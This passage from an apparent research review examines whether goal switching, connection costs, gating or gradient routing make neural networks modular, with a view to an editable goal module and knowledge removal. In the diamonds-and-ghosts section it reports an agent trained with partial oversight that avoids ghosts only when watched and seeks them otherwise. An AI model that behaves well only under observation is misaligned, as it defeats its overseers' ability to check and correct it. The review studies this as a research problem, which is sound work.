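The group got the idea of tuning from another of Clune and colleagues' experiments, in which the goal changed only once. Networks that had become modular under a connection cost adapted to the new goal much faster than non-modular ones. None of these networks had been exposed to the new goal before, so none could have been tuned to the switch. This fits the group's view that modularity helps a system adapt to unfamiliar changes, whereas a system can handle a familiar change with a solution specific to it.

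The 2013 switching result makes the tuning explanation less convincing as a general rule, because those networks also alternated between just two goals and still became more modular. The explanation could still be right about the group's own networks. One simple test is to measure how quickly they recover after a switch. Networks tuned to the switch should recover within a few generations, but not when given a third goal built from L and R. If they recover slowly from the familiar switch too, the search has probably found neither a modular solution nor a tuned one. Another test is to start the search from a modular network, which tuned networks should displace if they have an advantage.

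The group proposed sampling the varying goals at random to prevent such tuning, though it recognised that the search might not cope with random switches. The retina task is too small to test the proposal properly. There are only 16 ways to combine the presence or absence of L and R into a yes or no, and only 10 depend on both. At 20 generations per goal, evolution would go through all 10 in 200 generations, while Clune and colleagues ran their experiments for 25,000. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of subgoals, and four subgoals would allow 65,536, which should be enough.

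### Modules under a goal that never changes

Modules can also evolve under a fixed goal, whether or not switching goals produces them reliably. In their main experiment, Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed at "L and R" and selected networks for both performance and low connection cost, measured as the total squared length of the connections. The connection cost influenced selection only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score Q over 50 runs was 0.42, compared with 0.18 for networks selected for performance alone.

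With a connection cost, the modules matched the structure of the task in about half the runs, although the task was chosen because it divides obviously into two halves. In 56% of these runs, the most modular division of the network put the left and right inputs in separate modules. In 39%, the network contained one unit that perfectly detected the left object and another that perfectly detected the right one. Neither result occurred in any run without the cost.

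Their explanation is that networks that perform perfectly exist at every level of modularity, but those with the least wiring are modular. Selection for performance alone does not favour networks with less wiring. Making mutations remove connections more often than they added them did not produce modules, even at ten times the rate. Results were similar when wiring was measured by the number of connections instead of their length, and when the inputs were placed in random order, which stops short connections from favouring a left–right split.

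The modular networks also adapted faster. When the goal changed from "L and R" to "L or R", they took a median of 3 generations to perform perfectly again, compared with 65 for networks evolved without a connection cost. For the opposite change, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations. Combining a connection cost with repeated switching produced higher modularity than either did alone. Clune and colleagues suggest that the cost created the first modules and selection for fast adaptation then strengthened them, which would explain this result.

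Later work by overlapping teams found more effects of connection costs. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) found that networks evolved with a connection cost were both modular and hierarchical, with modules made of smaller modules. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks that learned during their lifetimes which foods were safe to eat. The foods changed between summer and winter, and each network lived through three years. Every network faced this switching, but those evolved with a connection cost were significantly more modular than those evolved without one. They also learned new foods faster and forgot fewer old ones.

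Whether a penalty on connections favors modularity depends on how it is calculated. In the 2009 model, squaring the connection strengths made the penalty for the modular solution (1, 0) twice that for the tangled solution (½, ½). Counting connections instead favors the modular solution, which uses one connection rather than two. But counting alone would not single out the modular matrix, because under the first goal, a matrix that connected each output only to the other's input would be equally correct and have just as few connections. A sparse network therefore need not divide into the parts an experimenter has in mind.

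Clune and colleagues also evolved networks to detect whether any four pixels of the retina were on, a task with no natural division. A connection cost raised modularity here too, but less than on the ordinary retina task. If a network can have modules when its task has no parts, finding modules in an agent trained with a connection cost would be weak evidence that one of them holds its goal.

The type of mutation can also push networks towards modularity. Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, multiplied the strength by a random number instead. They argue this is closer to biology because mutations add to or subtract from the energy of molecular bonds, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy.

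The first example used two numbers that had to add up to 1, so the solutions lay on the same line as in the 2009 model. Additive mutations spread the population all along the line. Multiplicative mutations gathered it near the ends, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), because multiplication changes small numbers only slightly. If a connection has a strength of 0.01, adding a random number with a typical size of 0.05 will probably swamp it. Multiplying it by 1.27 gives 0.0127, so a connection that has nearly vanished tends to stay that way.

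Friedlander and colleagues then evolved pairs of matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product had to equal a target matrix. Even when the target is perfectly modular, infinitely many tangled pairs multiply to give it, because the second matrix can undo any mixing done by the first. With a fixed modular target and no penalty on connections, evolution with additive mutations produced perfect but tangled solutions, while evolution with multiplicative mutations produced modular ones. If selection was too strict, however, networks got stuck in tangled solutions. The target also had to be modular in the strong sense that separate inputs control separate outputs. Additive mutations could also produce sparse networks if negative connection strengths were forbidden.

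A single network may also have to do different things at different times. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off until they settle into a stable pattern. For 500 generations, they selected networks for reaching one pattern. For the next 1,500, they selected networks for reaching either that pattern or a second one, depending on the genes' starting state. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states.

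Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example, the normalised score went from −0.1, slightly less modular than chance, to 0.7. Genes that kept the same state tended to end up in one module and genes that changed state in another. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner explain this by interference: a connection from a gene that changes to one that must stay the same tends to disturb the second gene, so selection removes the connection. Adding a third pattern divided the networks further. When every gene differed between the two patterns, networks still evolved to produce both but did not become more modular. As in Kashtan and Alon's experiments, changing the goal increased modularity only when part of the goal stayed the same.

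Evidence from nature is hard to use to tell the two mechanisms apart. Bacteria that live in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria in stable ones, which biologists have taken as support for varying goals. But Espinosa-Soto and Wagner point out that a bacterium usually responds to a new environment by changing which genes are active, without any mutation. Their mechanism would therefore predict the same correlation.

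The distinction also matters for the proposed goal module. Kashtan and Alon's networks had no goal cue, so they had to evolve after every switch. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's networks kept the same connections and produced different patterns from different starting states, much as an agent with a goal cue would keep the same weights and pursue different goals. Their result is therefore the closer parallel for a cued agent. Their networks also separated what stays the same from what changes, which resembles the separation alignment researchers want between skills and goals. But these networks had ten on-off genes, the two patterns were specified in advance, and nothing in the networks corresponded to planning or to knowledge of the world.

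## What switching objectives does to networks trained by gradient descent

In the evolutionary simulations, networks that recovered quickly after a switch left more copies of themselves than slower ones. Gradient descent normally trains only one network, so this selection doesn't occur. Each step lowers the loss on the current objective, and its calculation doesn't depend on how easily the network could adapt to the next one.

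Gradient descent also changes many parameters at once, including some that would be better left alone. Suppose a chain of two weights has output $cwx$, where $c$ and $w$ start at 1 and the input $x$ is always 1, and the goal changes from an output of 1 to an output of 2. A mutation could raise $c$ to 2 without changing $w$. Gradient descent on the squared error moves each weight in proportion to the other, so with small steps they rise together until both are about 1.41. If $w$ is part of a skill that is also needed for other goals, the switch has altered that skill.

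Part of the evolutionary account should carry over to gradient descent, which the 2009 matrix model in effect applied to a single matrix. That matrix became modular because the two goals shared a modular solution. Often, though, goals have no shared solution. If the correct answer for a photograph of an airplane is "yes" under one goal and "no" under the next, and the input doesn't indicate which goal applies, no fixed set of weights can give the correct answer under both.

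### Switching labels on small photographs

Chen and Murata (2020), in *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, tried this kind of switching on CIFAR-10. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill when training on a new one overwrites the weights it depends on. They replaced the ten class labels with a yes-or-no label and alternated its meaning between epochs (full passes through the 50,000 training images). In one epoch the label marked whether each image showed an airplane, and in the next, whether it showed a truck. The network received no input indicating the current goal. The correct label was the same under both goals for the 80% of images that show neither object and different for the rest.

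To calculate Q, Chen and Murata treated each of the network's 195 channels (feature maps, including the three colours of the input) as a node. The strength of the edge between two channels depended on how much the weights in the filter joining them varied. All the scores below come from their paper.

| Training | Q |
|---|---|
| None (average of 10 networks with random weights) | 0.1424 |
| Fixed goal, learning rate 0.07 | 0.1865 |
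| Truck for 100 epochs, then Airplane for 600 | 0.1933 |
| Fixed goal, with weight shrinkage | 0.1995 |
| Airplane and Truck in alternate epochs, with weight shrinkage, learning rate 0.1 | 0.2041 |
| Fixed goal, learning rate 0.01 (a later experiment) | 0.2339 |

The alternating network had a higher Q than the fixed-goal network, 0.2041 against 0.1865. But Chen and Murata also multiplied its filter weights by 0.99 at every switch, because they thought some pressure against strong connections was necessary. A network with that shrinkage but no switching reached 0.1995, about three-quarters of the way from the fixed-goal score to the alternating one. Shrinking every weight by the same proportion does not change Q, which depends only on the relative strengths of edges. Presumably, Q rises because training keeps restoring the weights the network uses while the others fade.

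The learning rate (the size of each step) is a bigger problem. Chen and Murata used 0.1 for the alternating network and 0.07 for the fixed-goal network, since fixed-goal training became unstable at 0.1. When they later trained a fixed-goal network at 0.01, it scored 0.2339, higher than the alternating network. Lowering the learning rate coincided with a rise in Q nearly three times as large as the one they attributed to switching. Each score for a trained network also comes from a single network. The alternating network still scored higher when they used Bird as the fixed goal (0.2203 versus 0.1856) and when they used CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes (0.2193 versus 0.1982). These repeats make luck a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out the shrinkage or the learning rates.

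Their graph also leaves out the layers after the last filters. Those layers would be a natural place for a network to separate recognising features from deciding which ones currently count as a "yes", so Q could miss the division that a goal module requires.

The alternating network had lower training accuracy than the fixed-goal one but learned new classes faster. Chen and Murata trained each network for another 50 epochs on Cat or Ship, neither of which had been a goal before. The alternating network was ahead on both, but by less on Ship. They attribute the smaller lead to Ship being similar enough to Airplane for the fixed-goal network to learn it quickly too. The network with shrinkage alone learned more slowly than the alternating one. A network trained on Truck and then on Airplane learned Cat at about the same speed as one trained only on Airplane, so training on two goals in sequence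 was not enough to speed up learning.

Modules may have little to do with this advantage. In the same paper, Chen and Murata kept the goal fixed and shrank only the connections between modules, redrawing the modules every ten epochs. This raised Q as high as 0.5506. The resulting network learned new classes faster than an ordinary fixed-goal network but not as fast as the alternating network, whose Q was only 0.2041. The comparison is rough because the learning rates differed here too, but it suggests that alternating goals helped mainly in some way other than increasing modularity, perhaps by preserving features useful for more than one class.

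Switching among more goals seemed to strengthen the effects. As Chen and Murata increased the number of goals from two to eight, Q tended to rise, new classes took less time to learn, and accuracy on the training goals fell. With only two goals, switching did not reliably speed up learning. Networks that alternated between Airplane and either Deer, Dog or Horse learned Ship more slowly than the fixed-goal network did.

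How long each goal should last depends on how many goals there are. Chen and Murata, in *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, trained networks on two to ten classes in rotation, with turns of 1, 10, 20 or 100 epochs, then measured how quickly they relearned Airplane. With turns of 100 epochs, networks with more than six goals were slow to relearn it. With ten goals, Airplane is absent for 900 epochs at a time, compared with nine when each turn lasts a single epoch, which would explain the slow relearning. With few goals, longer turns improved accuracy and did little harm to relearning.

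This companion study offers weaker evidence that varying goals prevents forgetting than its title suggests. It mainly compared its network with one trained only on Ship, which had never learned Airplane and so had nothing to relearn. The learning rates also differed, at 0.1 for varying goals and 0.01 for fixed ones. As evidence of modules, the study counts small wiring patterns, such as two units that both feed the same two others. Finding these patterns does not show that the network divides into parts, though they may be common in modular networks.

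### Adding two digits with changing multipliers

Airplane and Truck do not share subgoals in the way the retina tasks did. A reader of the AI Safety Camp group's posts described in a comment an informal experiment whose tasks came closer to doing so. The reader joined two handwritten digits, $x$ and $y$, into one image and trained some networks to predict $x + y$ and others to predict $ax + by$, where $a$ and $b$ were nonzero whole numbers from −8 to 8 that changed every 10 epochs. The networks received no goal cue. Training lasted 100 epochs, and both multipliers were 1 for the last 10, so all the networks finished on the same task.

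There are 256 possible pairs of multipliers and each run used only about ten, so a network was seldom trained on the same goal twice. The experiment is therefore a small test of the camp group's randomly sampled varying goals.

The reader then held one digit fixed, replaced the other with a random one, and measured how far the network's activations moved relative to their overall size. If each digit had its own part of the network, only one part should respond. This measure averaged about 0.68 ± 0.02 for networks trained on the fixed goal and 0.55 ± 0.05 for those trained on varying goals, with roughly four random seeds each. The second average excludes one or two runs in which the network failed to learn anything.

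A fall of about a fifth is encouraging for such a simple change, but the reader had reason to be dissatisfied with the measure. If training adds a large constant to some activations, their overall size grows while the movement stays the same, so the measure falls even though the digits are no more separate than before.

It is also unclear that these goals favour a separate unit for each digit. The last layer before the output had two units, and the intended solution puts $x$ in one and $y$ in the other. But the units could just as well carry $x + y$ and $x - y$, since

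$$ax + by = \frac{a+b}{2}(x+y) + \frac{a-b}{2}(x-y),$$

and a switch would again change only the final weights. The varying goals do prevent the network from discarding everything except the sum, which is all that the fixed goal requires. They ensure that both digits are still recoverable near the output. Whether each has its own unit is a separate matter, and one on which these goals are neutral.

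### How gates can protect what a network has learned

If every switch overwrites the weights, a network never accumulates separate skills. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, worked out conditions under which gradient descent avoids this. Their network consists of several paths. Each path $p$ has a matrix of weights $W^p$ and a gate $c^p$, a single number that scales the path's contribution to the output:

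$$y = \sum_p c^p\, W^p x .$$

In the simplest case there are two paths and two tasks. The network trains on one task for a block of time, then on the other, and keeps alternating. It never receives the identity of the task or a signal that the task has changed. Gradient descent adjusts weights and gates together,

$$\tau_w \frac{dW^p}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^p}, \qquad \tau_c \frac{dc^p}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial c^p},$$

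where a larger $\tau$ means slower change. In the main simulation, $\tau_w$ was 1.3, $\tau_c$ was 0.03, and each block lasted 1 unit of time. The loss $L$ contains the squared error plus two penalties. One discourages negative gates and the other keeps the total size of the gates near 1.

Sandbrink and colleagues then reduce each path to a pair of numbers, $w^p$, giving how much of task 1's answer and how much of task 2's answer it produces. Let $\varepsilon$ be the desired output minus the actual one. The equations become

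$$\tau_w \frac{dw^p}{dt} = c^p\,\varepsilon, \qquad \tau_c \frac{dc^p}{dt} = w^p\cdot\varepsilon - (\text{penalty term}).$$

A path learns in proportion to how far its gate is open, and the gate opens in proportion to how much the path would help correct the error.

Suppose the paths have specialised, with $w^1 = (1, 0)$ and $w^2 = (0, 1)$, and that gate 1 is fully open and gate 2 closed. When task 2 begins, the network outputs (1, 0) instead of (0, 1), so the error $\varepsilon$ is (−1, 1). Gate 1 starts to close because $w^1 \cdot \varepsilon$ is −1, and gate 2 starts to open because $w^2 \cdot \varepsilon$ is +1. The error also pushes path 1's weights towards task 2, but much more slowly. Leaving the penalties aside, the gates begin to move at a rate of 1/0.03, or about 33, and the weights at 1/1.3, or about 0.8. Gate 1 therefore closes, and the error disappears, before path 1 forgets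 much of task 1.

A network could instead have learned task 1 in both paths, so that $w^1 = w^2 = (1, 0)$, with both gates half open. It would perform task 1 and satisfy the penalties just as well. But when task 2 begins, no setting of the gates can produce the right answer, so the weights of both paths have to change and the network loses its ability to perform task 1. Sandbrink and colleagues call this the forgetful regime and the other the flexible regime.

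The networks are forgetful at first, and their weights realign with the current task in every block. They become flexible through a feedback loop. The random starting weights make one path slightly better at task 1, so its gate opens slightly wider during task 1 and it learns more of that task than the other path does. When task 1 returns, the gate opens wider still. By the later blocks, the weights barely change and the gates switch between tasks.

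For a fully specialised pair of paths, the equations have an exact solution under a symmetry assumption. Let $\bar w$ measure specialisation, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and let $\bar c = c^1 - c^2$. During a switch,

$$\bar w = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\tau_c}{2\tau_w}\left(1 - \bar c^{\,2}\right)} .$$

Halfway through, when the gates are equal and $\bar c = 0$, specialisation has dropped only to 0.994 with the time constants above. If gates and weights changed at the same speed, it would drop to 0.71.

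The flexible regime required fast gates, strong enough penalties, and long enough blocks. When tasks have many independent components, the gate doesn't have to be made faster deliberately, because each component adds to the gate's rate of change. With four paths and two tasks, the network spread each task over several paths unless Sandbrink and colleagues added a penalty on the weights. With the penalty, the unused paths faded away. Most of the analysis assumes that the tasks require unrelated answers to the same input. When the tasks overlapped, the flexible regime largely persisted but gradually weakened.

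Sandbrink and colleagues also tested an ordinary two-layer linear network that has no paths, which partly answers the objection that the engineers built the modules themselves by designing the paths and gates. When they made the second layer learn faster and penalised its weights, units in the first layer specialised in one task or the other and weights in the second layer acted as gates. Without these changes, the network stayed forgetful. They also attached the gated layer to an image classifier with about 90% accuracy on handwritten digits and alternated between the normal labels and a rearranged set. After the first few switches, the combined network recovered its accuracy quickly, whereas the original classifier had to relearn the task each time. They describe this as a limited proof of concept.

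This is probably the closest gradient descent has come to what the camp group hoped for: a few numbers determine which task the network performs, and the rest of the network holds the skills. But the gates change only in response to the loss, so once training stops, they stay at whatever setting suited the last task. The modules also differ from what the group wanted because each path holds a whole task, so two goals that both needed navigation could each end up with a separate copy of it. A version with a gate for every output of every path was better at reusing skills across tasks, and it learned new tasks assembled from parts of old ones much faster than a forgetful network did.

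### Long blocks or constant mixing

Sandbrink and colleagues found that longer blocks produced more specialisation even when total training time stayed the same. They write that, as far as they know, their model is the first simple neural network to benefit from long blocks rather than interleaved training, which alternates examples or short turns from different tasks.

Ordinary networks tend to do worse when they learn tasks in blocks, completing each task before starting the next, than when the tasks are interleaved. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) compares the two schedules on three tasks, called Push, Hit and Stack. Interleaving gave better results than any of the six possible block orders, because a network that began with Push, for example, had lost much of that skill by the time it had learned Hit and Stack.

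The two findings are compatible. The blocked network was trained on each task only once, so nothing in its training encouraged anything like a gate to form. Sandbrink and colleagues' network returned to each task many times, and it also forgot in the early blocks. A developer who only lengthened the blocks in an ordinary training run should expect more forgetting and might not get modules.

Modules protect a network from forgetting if it already has them. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) trained networks on task A, then task B, then A again. A network whose built-in modules received separate inputs stayed accurate throughout, regardless of how similar the tasks were. An undivided network's accuracy depended on the similarity of the tasks and the scale of its starting weights. Because the modules were there from the start, this experiment cannot show that alternating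 between tasks creates them.

Training in stages can also help language models, though the experiment that showed this did not measure modularity. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models learned procedures expressed as graphs, code or natural language. Training on graphs first and natural language second gave 78% accuracy on natural language, compared with 38% for training on both together with the same budget. But training on code first also gave 38%, which was worse than the 54% from training on natural language alone. The paper attributes the benefit of graphs to how quickly the models learned them, which gave the second stage a strong start. This is an ordinary curriculum effect and can occur without the network dividing into parts.

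### Hidden goals and stated goals

Whether the network receives a cue for the current goal changes the problem more than the switching schedule does. For example, a network might see two digits and have to add them under one goal and subtract the second from the first under another. If the goal is hidden and the two goals alternate within every batch, the answer that minimises squared error is the average of $x + y$ and $x - y$, which is $x$, so the network would learn to ignore the second digit. A hidden goal therefore has to stay the same long enough for the weights, or some fast-changing part such as a gate, to adapt to it.

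If a network is told its current goal, training can mix different goals, and the network can change its behaviour as soon as the goal changes, without feedback from a loss. But its weights can stay the same when the goal changes, so researchers studying how it represents the goal would have to compare its activations under different cues. If the goal is hidden, they could also compare its weights before and after a switch.

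Training can still produce modules when a network is told its current goal. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, give the example of a shopper choosing bananas. Someone who wants a snack now should choose a ripe one, and someone shopping for later in the week should avoid ripe ones. No weighted sum of ripeness and context (now or later) gives the right choice in all four cases, so a network has to combine the two in its hidden layer (the layer between input and output).

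In Johnston and Fusi's simulations, each input typically described three relevant features, two contexts and four irrelevant features. A network with one hidden layer learned between 1 and 20 yes-or-no tasks in each context. They also varied how the input encoded the features, from one dimension for each feature to one dimension for each combination of all the features. In the second case, for example, one dimension might respond only to green squares and another only to red circles.

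When each feature had its own input dimension, groups of hidden units formed that were active in one context and almost silent in the other, even with a single task. When the input mixed the features and there were many tasks, no such groups formed, but activity in the two contexts occupied separate subspaces. With mixed features and few tasks, neither kind of module formed. Johnston and Fusi used a low threshold for counting groups when mapping out these cases, requiring only that more than 5% of the hidden units be active in a single context.

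The proposed explanation for the unmixed inputs is that the hidden layer has to split the problem, and with many tasks, context is usually the only split that works for all of them. Splitting by context always works because every task is easy within one context. Splitting by something else, such as size, may work for one task, but each additional task rules out some of these alternatives. With mixed inputs, a weighted sum of the inputs can already solve each task, so the network doesn't need to split the problem, and its hidden layer takes on the structure of the required outputs instead.

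The activation function also affects where the separation between tasks appears. In the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied, tasks were separated in individual units when the units were softplus, but only in subspaces when they were tanh. An experimenter who looked only for groups of units could conclude that training on many tasks had produced modules in the softplus networks but not in the tanh networks, even though the choice of activation function has nothing to do with the goals.

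Johnston and Fusi also found that modular networks learned new contexts faster than unstructured networks when these resembled the old ones, but more slowly when they were unrelated. This fits the evolutionary finding that modularity helps only when goals share parts.

For alignment, though, this is the wrong way to divide the network. One group of units handles choosing for now and another handles choosing for later, and each contains its own rule for using ripeness. Researchers who want a goal module need the skills to stay shared while only the goal changes. A network with a separate module for every goal has several versions of its skills and no single place where researchers can edit the goal.

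### Learning the same skill twice

Standard networks seem prone to this kind of duplication. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a way to find the weights responsible for a given function. They freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. They train the mask for good performance on that function, with a penalty for each weight kept, so the remaining weights are roughly those the function needs.

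Csordás and colleagues first trained networks either to add or to multiply two numbers, with an input that stated which operation to perform. The arithmetic was modulo 100, so the networks gave only the last two digits of the answer. The two operations used partly different weights, especially in the middle layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many as addition. When the researchers kept only the weights used for addition and asked a feedforward network, in which signals pass straight from input to output, to multiply, it tended to add. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled. Training with a stated goal therefore produced some specialisation, but how separate the two operations were depended on the architecture.

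The second experiment tested whether networks reuse a skill. The network had to compute $a + b$ and $c + d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder could compute both sums. Csordás and colleagues found the weights needed for the first sum, deleted them, and tested the remaining network. In feedforward networks, accuracy on the first sum fell from 100% to 20% on average, but accuracy on the second was still 94%. In LSTMs, accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second. The networks had learned and stored addition separately for each sum.

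They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to both route information to the right place and transform it, and ordinary networks don't tend to keep these two jobs separate. How much two tasks shared depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation. This could be a problem for the camp group's first design, which relies on an agent using one set of navigation skills for all its goals. Keys and coins might share those skills because the agent sees and moves in the same way for both, but the agent might learn separate navigation skills for a goal that involves different inputs.

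### Separate parts with overlapping jobs

Even if switching raises Q substantially, the parts may still not do different things. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two recurrent modules of 25 units each and controlled the number of connections between them. Each module received one handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Ideally, each module would recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd.

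If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exists, then

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which is 0 when the modules are fully connected and approaches 0.5 as they become isolated. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a second network to read each digit from one module's activity, they disabled a module and checked which digit the system could no longer identify, and they compared a module's activity across inputs that had one digit in common. By all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q exceeded 0.4, and rose sharply only close to the maximum. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to $p = 1/9$, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. That is evidently enough for each module to take on much of the other's work.

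Specialisation also depended on the task and on resources. When the two digits tended to match, modules specialised less, since knowing one digit helped predict the other. When both modules received both digits, they divided the work only if each was too small to recognise both alone. Béna and Goodman reason that a network with plenty of capacity is under no pressure to share or reuse it. Specialisation changed even while a network processed a single input, and dropped as soon as the modules exchanged much information.

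Béna and Goodman fixed their modules in advance and never switched the goal, so switching might still have made the modules specialise. But their experiment does make small differences in Q hard to interpret. Chen and Murata's alternating network scored 0.2041 on a different kind of graph, so its score can't be compared directly with Béna and Goodman's. Still, a gain of less than 0.02 over a fixed goal gives little reason to expect any change in what the parts do. The findings about capacity also give reason to doubt that specialisation will appear on its own in very large networks, which have room for every part to learn a bit of everything.

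### Reinforcement learners and language models

No published experiment appears to repeatedly switch the objective of a large language model or large reinforcement learner and then measure whether modules form. The closest recent work lacks either the switching or the measurement.

Brown and Young switched goals only once and studied their agents' preferences, not modules. They found that when the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training changed how much the agents valued each feature. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* used a connection cost instead of switching goals. In one of its three environments, the cost led some networks to disconnect an action altogether.

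Language models already train on many different tasks, and the prompt usually states which one applies. Their training is therefore closer to Johnston and Fusi's setup, with stated goals and mixed batches, than to Kashtan and Alon's hidden goals or Chen and Murata's alternating labels. If results from a network with one hidden layer carried over, which is a large assumption, the form of any modules would depend on how the model encodes its inputs. Where an encoding mixes many features, the goals would be more likely to appear as directions in activation space than as groups of units, and a search based on Q would miss them.

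## Assigning each objective to its own part of the network

With plain goal switching, the trainer doesn't directly control whether modules form or what each one contains. The trainer can control both by choosing which parameters each piece of training data may change. For example, data about each goal might update only its own group of parameters. The trainer then knows where to find each module, but someone has to label at least some of the data with the goal or skill it belongs to.

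### Masking the gradients

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method that most later experiments build on. The trainer first labels some of the data, for example by marking every story that mentions trees, and sets aside a region of the network for it. During training, the network processes each example in full, but a mask on the gradients stops labeled examples from updating anything outside their region. After training, the trainer can delete that region (ablation) or keep it and delete another one.

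In its simplest form, the masked update for parameter $\theta_j$ is

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta \sum_{i} m_j^{(i)}\, \frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $z_i$ is an example in the batch, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_j^{(i)}$ is 1 if example $i$ may change this parameter and 0 if it may not. Setting every mask to 1 gives ordinary gradient descent.

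Cloud and colleagues apply the mask at an earlier point in the calculation. Training software works out gradients backwards from the loss, and for a unit $v$ that feeds into units $u$, the masked version is

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Setting an $\alpha$ to 0 stops the learning signal on that path, so the signal doesn't reach parameters in earlier layers either. The forward calculation from input to output stays the same.

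In a small test, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They routed digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the other 16, and penalised large values. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5–9, but its output for 0–4 was almost constant because very little information about those digits had reached that half.

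The same approach worked on a language model with 303 million parameters. In its middle and later layers, the word "California" was routed to one of the values that each layer passes to the next. Adding a constant to that value afterwards steered the model towards writing about California. The value also became associated with other words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although none of them had been routed there.

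Deleting a region can also damage abilities that the trainer wants to keep. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two biology documents. The loss ended up 0.18 above its original value on the biology texts and 0.03 above on web text, so the lasting damage was mostly to biology.

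### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing on an agent that moved around a 5 × 5 grid. The agent was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could tell which one it had reached only if that square was under oversight. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when the trainers could check.

The agent's network had two experts (sub-networks) and a gate, a third network that set the weight given to each expert. When an episode with oversight ended at a diamond, it updated the diamond expert but not the ghost expert, and trained the gate to favour the diamond expert. Episodes with oversight that ended at a ghost trained the ghost expert in the same way. Episodes without oversight updated the whole network. After training, the researchers used the diamond expert on its own.

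With 5% oversight, the diamond expert did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much. It had some success even with 1%. One of the other methods was to punish the agent for reaching ghosts under oversight and reward it for reaching any other target. That agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise. An agent trained only on episodes with oversight failed to learn the task.

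This is one of the closest experiments to a goal module, but it isolates a goal together with the skill of reaching it. Both experts see the whole grid and each learns its own way of reaching its target, whereas the AI Safety Camp group wanted the goals to share navigation skills. The method also requires the agent to act sensibly with one expert missing, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that this will not be true in general.

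### Why unlabelled data can end up in the right place

When some unwanted data is unlabeled, gradient routing has an advantage over filtering, which removes labeled data before training. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. When some of the relevant stories were unlabeled, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When all of them were labeled, the filtered model was the most resistant to relearning the knowledge.

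They explain this by absorption, the tendency for what the network learns from related but unlabelled examples to end up in the designated region too. Training on labelled examples first builds useful features there. Those features also reduce the network's error on similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

A two-parameter model shows how this could work. Suppose the network's output on Spanish text is $r + f$, where $f$ belongs to the designated region and $r$ to the rest. Both start at 0, and the correct output is 1. Labelled examples update only $f$, while unlabelled ones update both by the same amount. If half the examples have labels, $f$ grows twice as fast as $r$. Learning stops when they add up to 1, at $f = 2/3$ and $r = 1/3$, so deleting $f$ leaves a third of the skill. If the trainer discarded the labelled examples and trained $r$ alone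 on the unlabelled ones, $r$ would reach 1.

This happens only if the designated region is active on the unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which gives each kind of data its own expert and runs only that expert. DEMix sent unlabelled forest stories to its general expert, which learned about forests while the forest expert was inactive. Deleting the forest expert therefore removed the knowledge only if every forest story had a label.

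### Removing knowledge from language models

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption more directly in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Their variant, selective gradient masking, applies the mask to the parameter gradients in every layer. Data labelled for removal changes only the designated parameters. For some of the data to be kept, the method switches off the designated parameters so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other data updates the whole network.

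They tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. In each layer, the region designated for Spanish contained one of the 32 attention heads (units that move information between words) and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units.

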